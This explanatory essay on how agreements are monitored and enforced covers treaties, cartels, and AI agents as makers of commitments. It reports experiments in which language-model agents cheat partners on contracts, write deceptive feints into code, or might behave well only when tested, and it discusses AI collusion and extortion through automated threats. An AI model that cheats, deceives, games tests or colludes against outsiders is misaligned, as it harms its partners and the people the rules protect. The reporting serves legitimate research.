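# AI systems as enforcers of agreements and as enablers of collusion

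## What makes an agreement hold, and why does it hold a cartel as well as a treaty?

In an agreement, each party limits its own conduct on condition that the others do the same. Examples include two states capping their missile stocks, a supplier and a customer signing a contract, and three cement producers privately setting a price above the competitive level. Economists call such producers a cartel, meaning competitors who restrain competition and deter cheating among themselves by threatening punishment. Courts uphold contracts and prosecute cartels, but treaties, contracts and cartels share a weakness, because each party would usually do even better by breaking its promise while the others kept theirs.

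People have dealt with that weak point for centuries with inspectors, courts, deposits and feuds. Artificial intelligence may make some of this work much cheaper. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal on behalf of a person or organisation, its principal. A smart contract is a simpler program on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain together) that automatically carries out agreed terms when its conditions are met. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, suggests that AI systems could search a wider range of settlements, monitor agreements and act as mediators. Hammond and colleagues also expect AI to help with credible commitment, which means a promise or threat that others can see the maker will carry out. For instance, a program that has read a rival's secrets might credibly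 commit to erasing them, whereas a person cannot forget them at will. The survey calls this ability "dual-use" because it can make threats believable as well as promises.

### The work an agreement needs done

An agreement constrains its parties only if someone states the terms, detects apparent breaches, attributes them to a party, judges whether they were breaches, and punishes those that were. Monitoring means finding out whether the parties are keeping the agreement, and it covers detection and attribution. Enforcement means leaving a party worse off if it breaches the agreement than if it keeps it.

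A treaty sets out its terms in a text, but cartel members have more difficulty stating theirs because a written agreement is risky for them. Overgaard and Møllgaard (2005), in *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly*, separate two uses of information among rival firms. Talking about future intentions helps the firms reach a common understanding, and data on past prices and sales help them check that everyone is keeping to it. Firms can sometimes sustain high prices without communication or an agreement by reacting to one another, which economists call tacit collusion. But in the model in Harrington's (2011) *A Theory of Tacit Collusion*, firms all know that a price rise will be matched but not who should lead it or how far to go, and the price settles below the best one a cartel could sustain.

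Most of the classic theory concerns detection. In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, a paper on markets with few sellers, the economist George Stigler (1964) took it as an axiom that "all agreements whose violation would be profitable to the violator must be enforced". He argued that enforcement consists mostly of detection, because rivals will match a price cut once they know of it, and the seller who made it then gains nothing. If there is only a 1 percent chance that a rival hears of any one secret discount, a seller who gives the discount to n customers is detected with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That probability is 63.4 percent with 100 customers and nearly 100 percent with 1,000. Stigler concluded that collusion often works against many small buyers even where it fails against a few large ones.

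Some of his other observations also apply to arms control. He noted that legal cartels commonly inspected members' output, fixed their market shares, and used a formula to compensate members when sales strayed from the quotas. He thought this the ideal method where inspection was cheap, although the output records made the cartel easy for outsiders to discover. He also pointed out that governments often help cartels unwittingly. When an official opens sealed bids in public and reads out each bidder's price, every member of a bidding ring learns at once who undercut the others.

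Attribution and judgement are harder, because the evidence is noisy and the parties have reasons to lie. Stigler expected a price-cutter to protest his innocence or blame a disobedient subordinate, and buyers to invent discounts that no rival had offered. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) illustrates the statistical problem with a game of dice. A player who should lose about 15 rounds in 50 loses 20, which could easily be bad luck. If the player loses 400 in 1,000, the share of losses is the same, but luck is no longer a believable explanation because the excess has grown from about one and a half standard deviations to almost seven. More observations make the same suspicion much firmer, which is one reason to expect cheap machine monitoring to matter.

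### One calculation for missiles and for prices

Punishment deters cheating by lowering the cheater's future payoffs, and economists study it with repeated games, models in which the same parties face the same choice again and again. The parties might be two states with a ceiling on missiles or two firms with an agreed price. Each receives 10 in every month that both keep the deal. A party that cheats in secret receives 15 a month until the other notices. Once the deal has broken down, in an arms race or a price war, each receives 5 a month from then on. The unit could be millions of dollars or some measure of security. Both parties care somewhat less about later months, so a payoff next month is worth 0.93 of the same payoff now, a payoff in two months is worth 0.93², and so on.

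If there were only one month, 15 would beat 10 and nobody would comply. With an open future, keeping the deal is worth

10 + 10 × 0.93 + 10 × 0.93² + … = 10 / (1 − 0.93) = 142.9.

A party that cheats, and whose partner discovers it after L months, receives 15 for L months and 5 for ever after. The same rule for adding up the series gives (15 − 10 × 0.93ᴸ) / 0.07. Keeping the deal is at least as good when 10 ≥ 15 − 10 × 0.93ᴸ, that is, when

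0.93ᴸ ≥ (15 − 10) / (15 − 5) = 0.5.

Since 0.93⁹ is 0.520 and 0.93¹⁰ is 0.484, the deal holds with a delay of nine months but fails with ten. Overgaard and Møllgaard write the general condition with a temptation T, the extra profit from a month of cheating, and a deterrence D, the monthly loss after a breakdown. The right-hand side is T / (T + D), which is 0.5 here because both T and D are 5. The condition can also be rearranged to find how patient the parties must be.

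| Months until discovery | Value of cheating (keeping the deal: 142.9) | Lowest value of next month's payoff at which the deal holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.4 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 99.4 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 121.9 | 0.89 |
| 9 | 139.9 | 0.926 |
| 10 | 145.1 | 0.933 |
| 12 | 154.5 | 0.944 |

Fast detection therefore lets even quite impatient parties keep an agreement. If cheating were discovered after one month, the deal would hold even if the partners valued next month's payoff half as much as this month's.

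Cheating is rarely discovered after a fixed delay, so suppose instead that each month of cheating has a fixed chance q of being discovered. One month of cheating brings an extra 5 now. With probability q, the cheater is caught and, from next month, faces a future worth 5 / 0.07 = 71.4 instead of 142.9. The expected loss, discounted by one month, is 0.93 × q × 71.4, or 66.4q. The deal holds when 66.4q is at least 5, so q must be at least about 7.5 percent. At that rate, a party that cheated every month would go about 13 months on average before being caught, longer than the nine that a fixed delay allows. The average can be longer because random checks catch some cheaters at once, and an early loss counts for more than a late one.

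Rotemberg and Saloner found that the temptation to cheat also varies, with firms often having most to gain from undercutting a cartel when demand is high. If one busy month doubled the gain from cheating from 5 to 10, the chance of detection needed to deter it that month would also double, to 15 percent. A group that cannot detect cheating that reliably can aim for less. Stigler expected badly policed cartels to set prices not far above the competitive level, so that cheating would bring little gain. Similarly, an arms control treaty can set a modest limit that nobody gains much by breaking.

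The inequality shows only that an agreement can hold. Overgaard and Møllgaard stress that patient players in a repeated game usually have many equilibria (patterns of behaviour from which no one gains by departing alone), including permanent distrust. The parties still need to talk to settle on a cooperative one.

### False alarms

An inspector can also see a breach where there was none. Suppose that both parties comply, but each month there is a 1 percent chance that an error ends the deal for good. Its value V then satisfies

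V = 10 + 0.93 × (0.99 × V + 0.01 × 71.4),

which gives V = 10.664 / 0.0793 = 134.5 instead of 142.9. Measured against the 71.4 that each party could count on without any deal, the error removes about 12 percent of what the agreement is worth. It also makes cheating more tempting, since the cheater now puts a less valuable future at risk. In a month of cheating the alarm has to go off with a probability of at least 9.5 percent, against 1 percent in an honest month. A monitor that raises more alarms of every sort does not meet that standard. It has to tell guilt from innocence.

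Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modeled a cartel whose firms see the market price but not each other's output. A low price may mean that a firm overproduced or that customers bought less. The firms agree on a trigger price, and whenever the market price falls below it, they all compete for a fixed period before colluding again. Price wars therefore break out from time to time even though no firm has cheated and every firm knows this. The firms still go through with them because otherwise each firm could overproduce and blame weak demand. Green and Porter drew the lesson for authorities that recurrent price wars may help sustain collusion, although many observers had read them as a sign that it was failing.

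This cartel lacks attribution. The firms cannot identify a cheat and punish it alone, so each suspicion harms them all. Ending the punishment after a while, as Green and Porter's firms do, reduces the damage from mistakes but weakens the deterrent. In the worked example, limiting a breakdown to 12 months instead of letting it last for ever raises the value of the deal from 134.5 to 137.7 when the false-alarm rate is 1 percent. But even with no false alarms, the shorter punishment raises the chance of detection the deal needs from 7.5 to about 13 percent. Parties with poor evidence have to choose between harsh punishments that they will sometimes impose by mistake and mild ones that deter less.

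### Which of these numbers AI could move

AI could, at least in principle, strengthen most of these conditions. Software that compares invoices, sensor readings or satellite images every night would shorten the delay L and raise the chance of detection q. If it could also tell a slump in demand from a secret discount, or a civilian rocket launch from a missile test, there would be fewer false alarms and the parties could risk harsher penalties. An AI agent that responds to a breach within hours leaves the cheater only hours of extra profit. A penalty that a program carries out automatically is also more believable than one that a minister or a sales director has to order knowing it will hurt them too. Hammond and colleagues also suggest that agents able to act on complicated conditions could fill some of the gaps in ordinary contracts.

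Patience and payoffs are less open to change, since they depend on interest rates, elections, markets and weapons. Cheaters can also buy software. Stigler remarked that detecting secret price cuts will be as difficult as interested people can make it, and Hammond and colleagues list deception and hiding one's activities among the abilities that may leave AI agents with little trust by default. Whether q rises or falls on balance is an empirical question, and the answer will probably differ between counting missiles and auditing software.

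The calculation is the same for governments and cement producers. A shorter L holds a price agreement together in the same way it holds an arms limit together. Simple pricing algorithms may sometimes learn to punish undercutting without being programmed to.

### Agreements that monitoring cannot save

The calculation assumes that the victim of a breach will still be there next month and strong enough to hit back. Between states, this assumption can fail. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon observed that both sides lose something by fighting, so some peaceful division of whatever they are fighting over would leave both better off. He found two convincing reasons why rational leaders might still fail to agree on one. The first is that they have private information about their strength and resolve, and motives to misrepresent it. The second is a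 commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a bargain to war but one would have an incentive to break it later.

He illustrates the commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to an open gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise not to shoot. Meeting repeatedly does not help, because whoever is betrayed is dead and cannot retaliate.

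The same logic applies when attacking first gives an army a large advantage. Suppose the whole prize is worth 1 and each state loses 0.1 by fighting. If a state wins with probability 0.7 when it strikes first and only 0.3 when it has to defend, it will refuse any peaceful share below 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. Its rival will do the same, and because the two demands add up to 1.2, no division can satisfy both. If the probabilities were 0.55 and 0.45, each state would settle for 0.45 and a bargain would be possible. Fearon doubted that the extreme case explains many wars. He noted that even in July 1914, leaders with strong views about striking first did not reason this way. He thought such advantages more often make war likelier by shrinking the range of possible settlements.

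Fearon gave more weight to shifts in power over time. A rising state would promise not to exploit its future strength if this kept a declining rival from attacking now, but it cannot guarantee that it will keep the promise, and the rival knows this. Powell (2006) later argued that Fearon's different commitment problems share one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power. A LessWrong post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies the argument to a race for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and concludes that commitment problems add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops it.

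Better inspection can reduce the problem of private information if states accept it. But it does little to help a declining state that already has full information and fears what its rival will do in ten years. In that case, the parties need a promise that will still bind after the balance of power has changed. Whether machines could supply one depends on their ability to make commitments credible, which is different from their ability to monitor.

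### Who stands outside

If the same mechanisms hold a treaty and a cartel together, we need some other way to judge which agreements are good. *Coordination, Good and Bad* (2020), an essay that Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, published on his own website, proposes looking at who is left out of the coordinating group. His examples include citizens who sacrifice themselves for Nazi Germany, a lobbyist who bribes a politician, a voter who sells a vote, sellers who raise their prices together, and large operators of a blockchain who combine to attack it. In each example, a group cooperates against a wider group, often with real sacrifices by its members. Buterin grants that everyone coordinating with everyone would be better than everyone acting for themselves, but it does not follow that every step towards universal coordination is an improvement.

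Almost any agreement disappoints someone, so that alone does not make it collusion. An arms limit hurts arms manufacturers, and a contract with one supplier leaves another without the order. Collusion is therefore best defined as coordination that benefits its members at the expense of outsiders whom the rules are meant to protect. Competition law is meant to protect customers, so a price cartel is collusion. The supply contract is not, because the rules of the market were not designed to guarantee the other supplier that order. A treaty can also be collusion if two powers use it to divide a third country between them.

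Buterin adds that conduct alone often doesn't reveal collusion. Three independent sellers might charge between $5 and $10 for a product, depending on their costs, while three colluding sellers might charge between $8 and $13, so a price of $8.75 could come from either group. A ban on prices above $8 would punish honest sellers with high costs, so the law has to target the coordination itself.

He also explains why collusion often falls apart on its own. If three people divide a fixed sum by majority vote, any two of them can take everything, but the loser can then offer one of the winners a better split, so a new pair can always overturn the last division. Buterin presents this as a source of instability in politics. The instability also gives outsiders some protection, because today's loser may be in tomorrow's majority. A tool that let the first two bind themselves to each other would end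 the instability and make the third person's loss permanent.

Some institutions block enforcement on purpose. Under a secret ballot, voters cannot prove how they voted even if they want to, so a vote buyer cannot check what the money bought, and the corrupt bargain usually fails. The effect of information sometimes depends on who receives it. Overgaard and Møllgaard note that collusion is easier when rivals can see prices but customers cannot. When customers can compare prices, the effect is mixed. Undercutting becomes more rewarding, but the price war after a breakdown also becomes more severe, which strengthens the threat that holds the cartel together.

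Hammond and colleagues also consider whether cooperation is wanted when they classify how groups of AI agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal choose incompatible actions. In one of their experiments, which used language models that are now several generations old, a model trained on American driving rules and another trained on Indian ones failed to clear a path for an emergency vehicle in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Conflict, which they define broadly, is any outcome in which agents with partly different goals miss gains that all of them could have had. In tests they cite, language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution, and even the best model kept the resource from collapse in only 54 percent of runs. Collusion is undesirable cooperation between AI systems, as in a market that is supposed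 to be competitive.

Conflict and collusion can arise from identical payoffs. Two firms that receive 5 each in a price war, but could receive 10 each by not undercutting each other, have failed to cooperate in the same sense as two states in an arms race. The firms' customers benefit from that failure. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about one another. They warn that greater capability may make conflict and collusion worse, because the agents' own goals work against the result that people want.

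## How could AI agents bind themselves to a promise?

Fearon's declining state needs a promise from its rival that will still hold after the rival has grown stronger. People have few ways to give one. They can swear an oath, hand over hostages or sign a contract that a court will uphold, but nobody can directly inspect their intentions. An AI agent has more options. It could show the other party the code that will make its decision, or hand the decision to a program they share. It could post a deposit that it loses if it breaks its word. Its makers could also let the other party watch them train it to keep promises, much as a state might train its agents to refuse orders that breach a treaty.

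Agents can bind themselves to a deal by each leaving a deposit with a third party, who gives it to the other side if its owner cheats. In the earlier example, two parties received 10 each in a month when both kept the deal and 5 each when both broke it, and a lone cheat received 15. Suppose that the cheat's victim receives 0 and that the parties deal with each other for only one month, so neither can punish the other later. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party earns 5 more by cheating, whatever the other does. Now suppose each leaves a deposit of 6. If the other side keeps the deal, a party earns 10 by keeping it too and 15 − 6 = 9 by cheating. If the other side cheats, a party earns 0 + 6 = 6 by keeping the deal and 5 by cheating too, because the two lost deposits cancel out. Any deposit above 5 makes keeping the deal the better choice in both cases, provided that the third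 party is reliable and can recognise cheating.

In game theory, a mediator is a shared program that makes decisions for the parties that join it. It might keep the deal for both parties if both join, but cheat on behalf of a party that joins alone. A party that stays out when its partner joins then gets at most 5, compared with 10 if it joins too.

### Programs that read each other

Showing code can work without a deposit or a third party's judgement. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, started from the fact that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a text that other programs can read. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's text before it chooses. Suppose that both players submit this one:

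*If the other program's text equals mine, cooperate; otherwise defect.*

The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player receives 10. If one player submits a different program, the texts no longer match and the other program defects. The player who switched then earns 5 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. Neither player gains by switching alone, and Tennenholtz calls such a set of programs a program equilibrium. In the repeated game, a cheat kept the extra profit until the partner noticed. Here the partner's program reacts to the changed code before the cheat earns anything, so the deal holds even in a single round.

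Tennenholtz proved that programs can use the same method to sustain any outcome the players' strategies can produce, as long as each player gets at least the payoff that the others could hold them down to, which is 5 here. For example, the programs could have player A cooperate 60 percent of the time and player B cooperate always. A expects 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 15 = 12, and B expects 0.6 × 10 = 6. B has no reason to submit a different program, since A's program would then defect and leave B with 5 at most. Readable code can therefore lock in a lopsided bargain as well as a fair one, but it doesn't guarantee a bargain, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

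The matching program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, which is why Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Because it compares spelling, two programs that follow the same rule defect against each other if they are written in different languages or give a variable different names. A list of acceptable texts would help a little, but someone would have to draw it up in advance. If each program instead ran the other to see what it does, the first would run the second, which would run the first again, and so on without end.

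Barasz and colleagues replace comparing texts with searching for a proof. Their FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, each needs a proof about the other, and Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, resolves the apparent circularity. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. Call the two programs F and G, and let A be the statement that F cooperates with G, and B the statement that G cooperates with F.

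1. By F's design, if B is provable, then A is true. By G's design, if A is provable, then B is true.
2. A proof of "A and B" would yield a proof of each part. So if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true.
3. Löb's theorem applies to exactly this form, so "A and B" is provable.

Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate. The argument depends on what the programs do, so it also works for FairBots written in different languages. A defector can't exploit FairBot unless arithmetic proves false statements.

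FairBot cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although defecting would give it a payoff of 15. The paper's PrudentBot therefore also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against the unconditional cooperator. Barasz and colleagues defend this with the example of a cold virus, which "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, yet people feel no obligation to infect their friends in return.

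They claim only that such cooperation is possible, because their agents exchange source code with perfect reliability and may need impossibly long computations. Simulating the other agent might take less computation than proving how it will behave. Two programs that simulate each other could continue forever, but the chain eventually stops if each occasionally cooperates without running a simulation. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* extends an earlier program by Oesterheld (2019) to a much wider range of bargains. It also proves that simulating programs cannot reach all of Tennenholtz's outcomes unless they share a source of random numbers.

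### What a model's weights reveal

A present-day language model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, rather than from a short decision rule that others could read. Even if a developer publishes all the weights, a rival will still not know what the model will do when it has a chance to cheat.

Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* examines the ways powerful AI systems might make their promises believable and finds a serious obstacle to each. The essay comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict involving advanced AI. Mutual transparency, on which program equilibrium depends, suits systems with compact, elegant designs. Systems produced by large-scale training may be as opaque to one another as human brains are, and more varied. An agent could rebuild itself in a readable form, but it might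 first arrange something in the outside world that lets it cheat anyway.

Leskelä compares the problem to predicting a worm's behaviour from its wiring diagram, which researchers still cannot do even though the worm has only 302 neurons. The comparison somewhat overstates the difficulty, because a wiring diagram omits the strength of the connections, whereas anyone who holds a model's weights can run the model. A suspicious partner could give a copy hundreds of staged opportunities for betrayal. The results would be real evidence but not proof, because a model that can recognise a test might behave well only when tested.

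The agents might instead hire a far more capable arbitrator to examine them and vouch for their intentions, without punishing anyone. This would be expensive, and even a much more intelligent system might fail to understand them. A looser arrangement relies on existing chains of trust. If A trusts B because they share components, and B trusts C because of their history, A and C can deal through B.

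Simple automatic devices are easier to understand. Leskelä's example is a Soviet system that could launch a nuclear retaliation based on sensor readings alone. Such devices handle complicated conditions badly, and mistakes in nuclear warning systems have nearly caused launches. A principal can also send a delegate with different incentives, such as a manager who must keep a company in a market at any cost and will therefore fight a new competitor. An AI delegate may be as opaque as its principal. Leskelä suggests training one openly for a single negotiation, although keeping the bargain afterwards would probably require a more general agent. Reputation helps when the parties expect to meet again, but they still face the same problem as Fearon's gunslingers, because an agent with long-term plans might behave honestly until the stakes are high enough to justify eliminating its partner.

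Even if a test established that a particular model keeps its promises, the partner would still need to know that this model made the decision. Cryptography can prove which program ran. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) reported that such proofs could handle networks the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but made them run 10 to 20 times slower. The speed may have improved since, but such a proof would still not show what the model will do next.

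### Experiments with contracts, mediators and readable code

Without a binding device, language-model agents often break their agreements. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a catering contract in ordinary English and then carry it out over several weeks of payments and production. Prices moved at random, food spoiled, deliveries went missing, and nobody enforced the contract. The agents cheated partners who were keeping to the contract in 16 to 90 percent of episodes, and making it easier to fulfil did not stop them. Telling the agents not to cheat, or describing institutional penalties to them, cut the rate to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent, but they then earned significantly less. The agents also wrote poor contracts when conditions were uncertain. In one such setting, only three of nine pairings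 of models agreed on terms that benefited both sides, and the agents rarely added clauses for contingencies unless prompted.

Agents break some promises for reasons other than greed. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines agents that promise things they have no means of doing in their deployment. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested what happens when someone in a simulated workplace chat tells an agent to forget a promise. Larger models, and models that reason before answering, dropped the promise when anyone directly told them to. Smaller models kept it even after the person they had promised released them. The paper recommends a rule that makes release depend on a person's standing in the promise rather than their seniority. An agent is of little use to the other party if any bystander can talk it out of its commitments, even if it made them honestly.

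Researchers have also given agents automatically enforced contracts. In *Get It in Writing* (2022), Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell trained reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards, in games where one agent could propose binding payments that depended on how the players behaved. The contracts overcame social dilemmas, where everyone gains if all cooperate but each does better by defecting. But Sun and colleagues point out that the proposing agent could learn to keep nearly all the gains and leave the others barely better off than without a contract.

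*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison using six language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. The models played four social dilemmas in every possible combination and were told to maximise their own points. In the mediator and contract conditions, each agent proposed a design, the group voted, and the players then chose whether to accept the winning design. In the table below, 0 percent means everyone defects and 100 percent means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulated process in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more.

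| Mechanism | Cooperative gain reached by the mixed group | After switching to better earners |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners' partners | 23% | not measured |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32% | not measured |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract with payments | 80% | 100% |

In theory, every mechanism in the table can support full cooperation, so the differences come from how the models play. Some models also gained more than others, which the averages don't show. Under contracts, both Gemini versions scored higher than they would have if everyone had cooperated, at 106 and 114 percent, while Claude reached 56 percent and the older GPT-4o 45. Tewolde and colleagues remark that Claude was sometimes "overly nice". *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*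 (2026), which let agents write contracts in anything from formal code to plain language, also reports that agents do poorly when the parties' positions are unequal.

The experimenters' software carried out every payment and every mediator's plan, so *CoopEval* tests only whether models choose good commitments when somebody else makes them binding. Tests that use readable code come closer to showing whether models could themselves make commitments binding.

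*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) first tested whether language models can understand a strategy from its code. The researchers gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84 percent after they scrambled every name. Having a model predict behavior is far more flexible than comparing the programs' texts, but a model that misjudges about one program in eight will sometimes punish an honest partner or trust a cheat.

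They then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs that played on their behalf. Over ten stages, each agent saw its opponent's previous program and could rewrite its own. They told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents wrote feints into their code but did not substantially outscore their opponents. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated competition among the three types, honest agents could survive in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, although a population of deceivers was also stable. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's coins, the agents told only to maximise their score drove out both other types.

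In this set-up, a model whose weights are unreadable can still commit itself by writing a short program that its partner understands and letting that program decide. But the commitment covers only what the program controls. In the experiment, it lasted ten rounds, after which the model could write a different program. Both sides could also rely on the program they read being the one that ran.

### Threats

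A device that makes promises believable also makes threats believable. Suppose the attacker would lose 2 and the victim 20 in an attack, and the attacker demands 8 to hold off. If the victim refuses, the attacker would only lose 2 by attacking, so a victim who knows this can ignore the demand. But if the attacker has handed the decision to a program that automatically attacks when the victim refuses, the victim has to choose between losing 8 and losing 20, and pays. *Back-fire Risks*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's online course, warns that commitment can be used for extortion in this way. It adds that the ability to punish, which cooperation often depends on, can likewise do both good and harm.

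One reply is that agents could refuse, openly and without exception, to give in to threats. An attacker that expects a refusal has no reason to make a threat, since it would gain nothing by making it and lose 2 by carrying it out. This works if the attacker can recognise a refuser in advance. If it cannot, and a share r of its targets gives in, its average gain from a threat is 8r − 2(1 − r), which is positive once r exceeds 20 percent. Refusers are then attacked too, because enough other targets give in to make threats profitable.

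An attacker that commits first forces the victim to choose between losing 8 and losing 20, but if the victim has already committed to refusing, the attacker has nothing to gain. Both therefore have a reason to commit early, before they know what the other has done, which the Foundation's course discusses as the commitment race. If both do so, the attack goes ahead and they lose a combined 22. An agent that commits to refusing threats also has to distinguish extortion from legitimate penalties, because if it ignored every threatened loss, it would ignore the sanctions that hold a treaty together.

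Leskelä gives a better reason for hope. Many ways to prove an intention require work from the other side, such as examining code or paying an arbitrator. The target of a threat can refuse to do that work, whereas trading partners both want the proof. A kidnapper, for example, could hardly hire a lawyer to draft an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. Simple automatic devices are an exception because they need little explanation, and they suit destruction better than trade. Refusing to listen may therefore protect an agent from elaborate threats by opaque systems, but much less from crude, easily understood ones.

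### Attacks on commitment devices

Blockchain markets show how well commitment devices hold up when strangers can profit from subverting them. Smart contracts hold deposits and pay them out according to preset rules, without a court. In 2023, Sun and colleagues, most of whom worked for blockchain companies or foundations, estimated the incentives in these markets at several million to billions of dollars.

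A blockchain transaction commits a trader to stated terms, and the operator who assembles the next block of the ledger can see those terms before the transaction takes effect. The operator can simulate the trade and insert its own orders around it. If a token costs 100 and a trader has committed to buying at up to 105, the operator can buy ahead of the trader (known as front-running), push the price up and sell to the trader at close to 105. The code executes the trade on the agreed terms, but the trader pays almost 5 more per token.

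Mediators can take bribes. Sun and colleagues describe two drivers at a junction who follow random signals from a mediator. Each driver expects a payoff of 4.3, but one who bribes the mediator for the most favourable signal gets 7 every time, so the driver would still gain after paying a bribe of about 2. Because the signals are supposed to be random, no single signal proves that the mediator cheated.

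Deposits fail to deter a breach that earns more than the penalty. In the worked example, a deposit of 6 was enough to deter a breach that gained 5, but it would not deter a party that could gain 50 from one well-timed breach. Proving correct behaviour took a lot of resources, and most systems in 2023 relied on catching and punishing cheats afterwards. Sun and colleagues cite an incident that April in which someone exploited this weakness, causing a loss of $20 million.

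An attacker can also tamper with the information that reaches the contract. It might flood the network so that a rival's commitment never arrives, or feed the contract false reports. A smart contract could hold deposits from two states that had agreed to limit their missiles, but it would pay out according to whatever missile count it received.

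## Can an AI inspector check compliance without exposing secrets?

Two states that leave deposits with a smart contract still need someone to count their missiles. They could send inspectors to each other's bases, but governments have seldom agreed to this. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain this reluctance, since a state can prove that it is not arming by letting the other side inspect. The difficulty is that an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how the base is laid out and perhaps how to attack it.

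Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. A deal has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. In the earlier example, keeping the deal was worth 142.9 to each party, and the deal held if cheating had at least a 7.5 percent chance of being discovered each month. The table adds invented figures for three kinds of access and for an ideal inspector.

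| Access | Monthly chance of catching a cheat | Value to the inspecting state of attacking with what it has learned |
|---|---|---|
| Spying only | 4% | 120 |
| Visits to declared bases | 6% | 135 |
| Visits anywhere at short notice | 12% | 150 |
| A thorough inspector that reports only whether the state is complying | 12% | 120 |

Spying and visits to declared bases catch too few cheats. Visits to any site, declared or not, catch enough, but they make an attack worth more than the deal. Only the option in the last row catches enough cheats and keeps the deal worth more than an attack.

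Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War although it had nothing to hide. Its leaders feared the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Because of this obstruction, the inspections never reassured other governments, and this failure contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on inspections to make sure Germany stayed weaker. The most successful limits of that period covered large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor on its own.

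Better inspection alone would not produce treaties. According to the New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement*, a 2026 book by Vaynman, uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can also make arms control between rivals possible.

### The design of an AI inspector

An AI inspector examines one party's confidential data and tells the other party only whether the first is keeping the agreement. Suppose A wants to show B that it is keeping a promise without opening its files to B. An inspection would go as follows.

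1. A and B agree on the questions, the form of the answers and the model that will give them.
2. The inspector reads all of A's relevant records, which could run to millions of documents.
3. It asks A for anything that seems important and missing, such as the invoices behind an entry in the accounts.
4. It reports its answers to both parties, along with how complete A's records seemed and whether it found signs of an attempt to mislead it.
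5. The operator deletes A's data, and the inspector keeps no memory of it.

Human auditors already do most of this, but they can't read everything and they can't forget what they have read.

The first step protects A more than it might seem to, because yes-or-no answers that each reveal very little can together reveal a lot. If B could choose its questions freely, it could find a bunker on a map of a million squares with just 20 questions, because each answer halves the number of squares left and 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The parties therefore need to fix the questions in advance and limit how often B can ask them. The requests in step 3 should go to A alone, since a request for a particular site's fuel records would reveal to B that the site exists.

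*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues at Google, 2025) describes a small version of such an inspector. A regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data unsafely, and the company wants to keep its code and database private. They agree on a model and a fixed instruction, and the system lets the model output only YES or NO. The paper sets three conditions for trusting such a model. It must retain nothing between uses. Fixed limits that both parties can check must govern its inputs and outputs. It must also be capable of the task and behave as both parties expect. In early 2025, Shumailov and colleagues thought developers could meet each condition only in part.

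To illustrate what full trust might require, they imagine a chip built to run one published model. The parties X-ray the chip and compare it with the blueprints, enclose it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and switch off the power to wipe its memory. With an ordinary computer, A can't be sure that the inspector isn't copying A's files to B.

### Secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs

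A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that can prove which program it is running and hide the program's data from the machine's owner. To check an enclave, A sends it a fresh random number, which prevents the owner from reusing an old proof. The processor computes a hash of the program, a short string that serves as its fingerprint, and signs the hash and the number with a secret key held in the hardware. A verifies the signature with the matching public key and checks that the hash matches that of the program it agreed to. A can then send encrypted data to a program it has identified.

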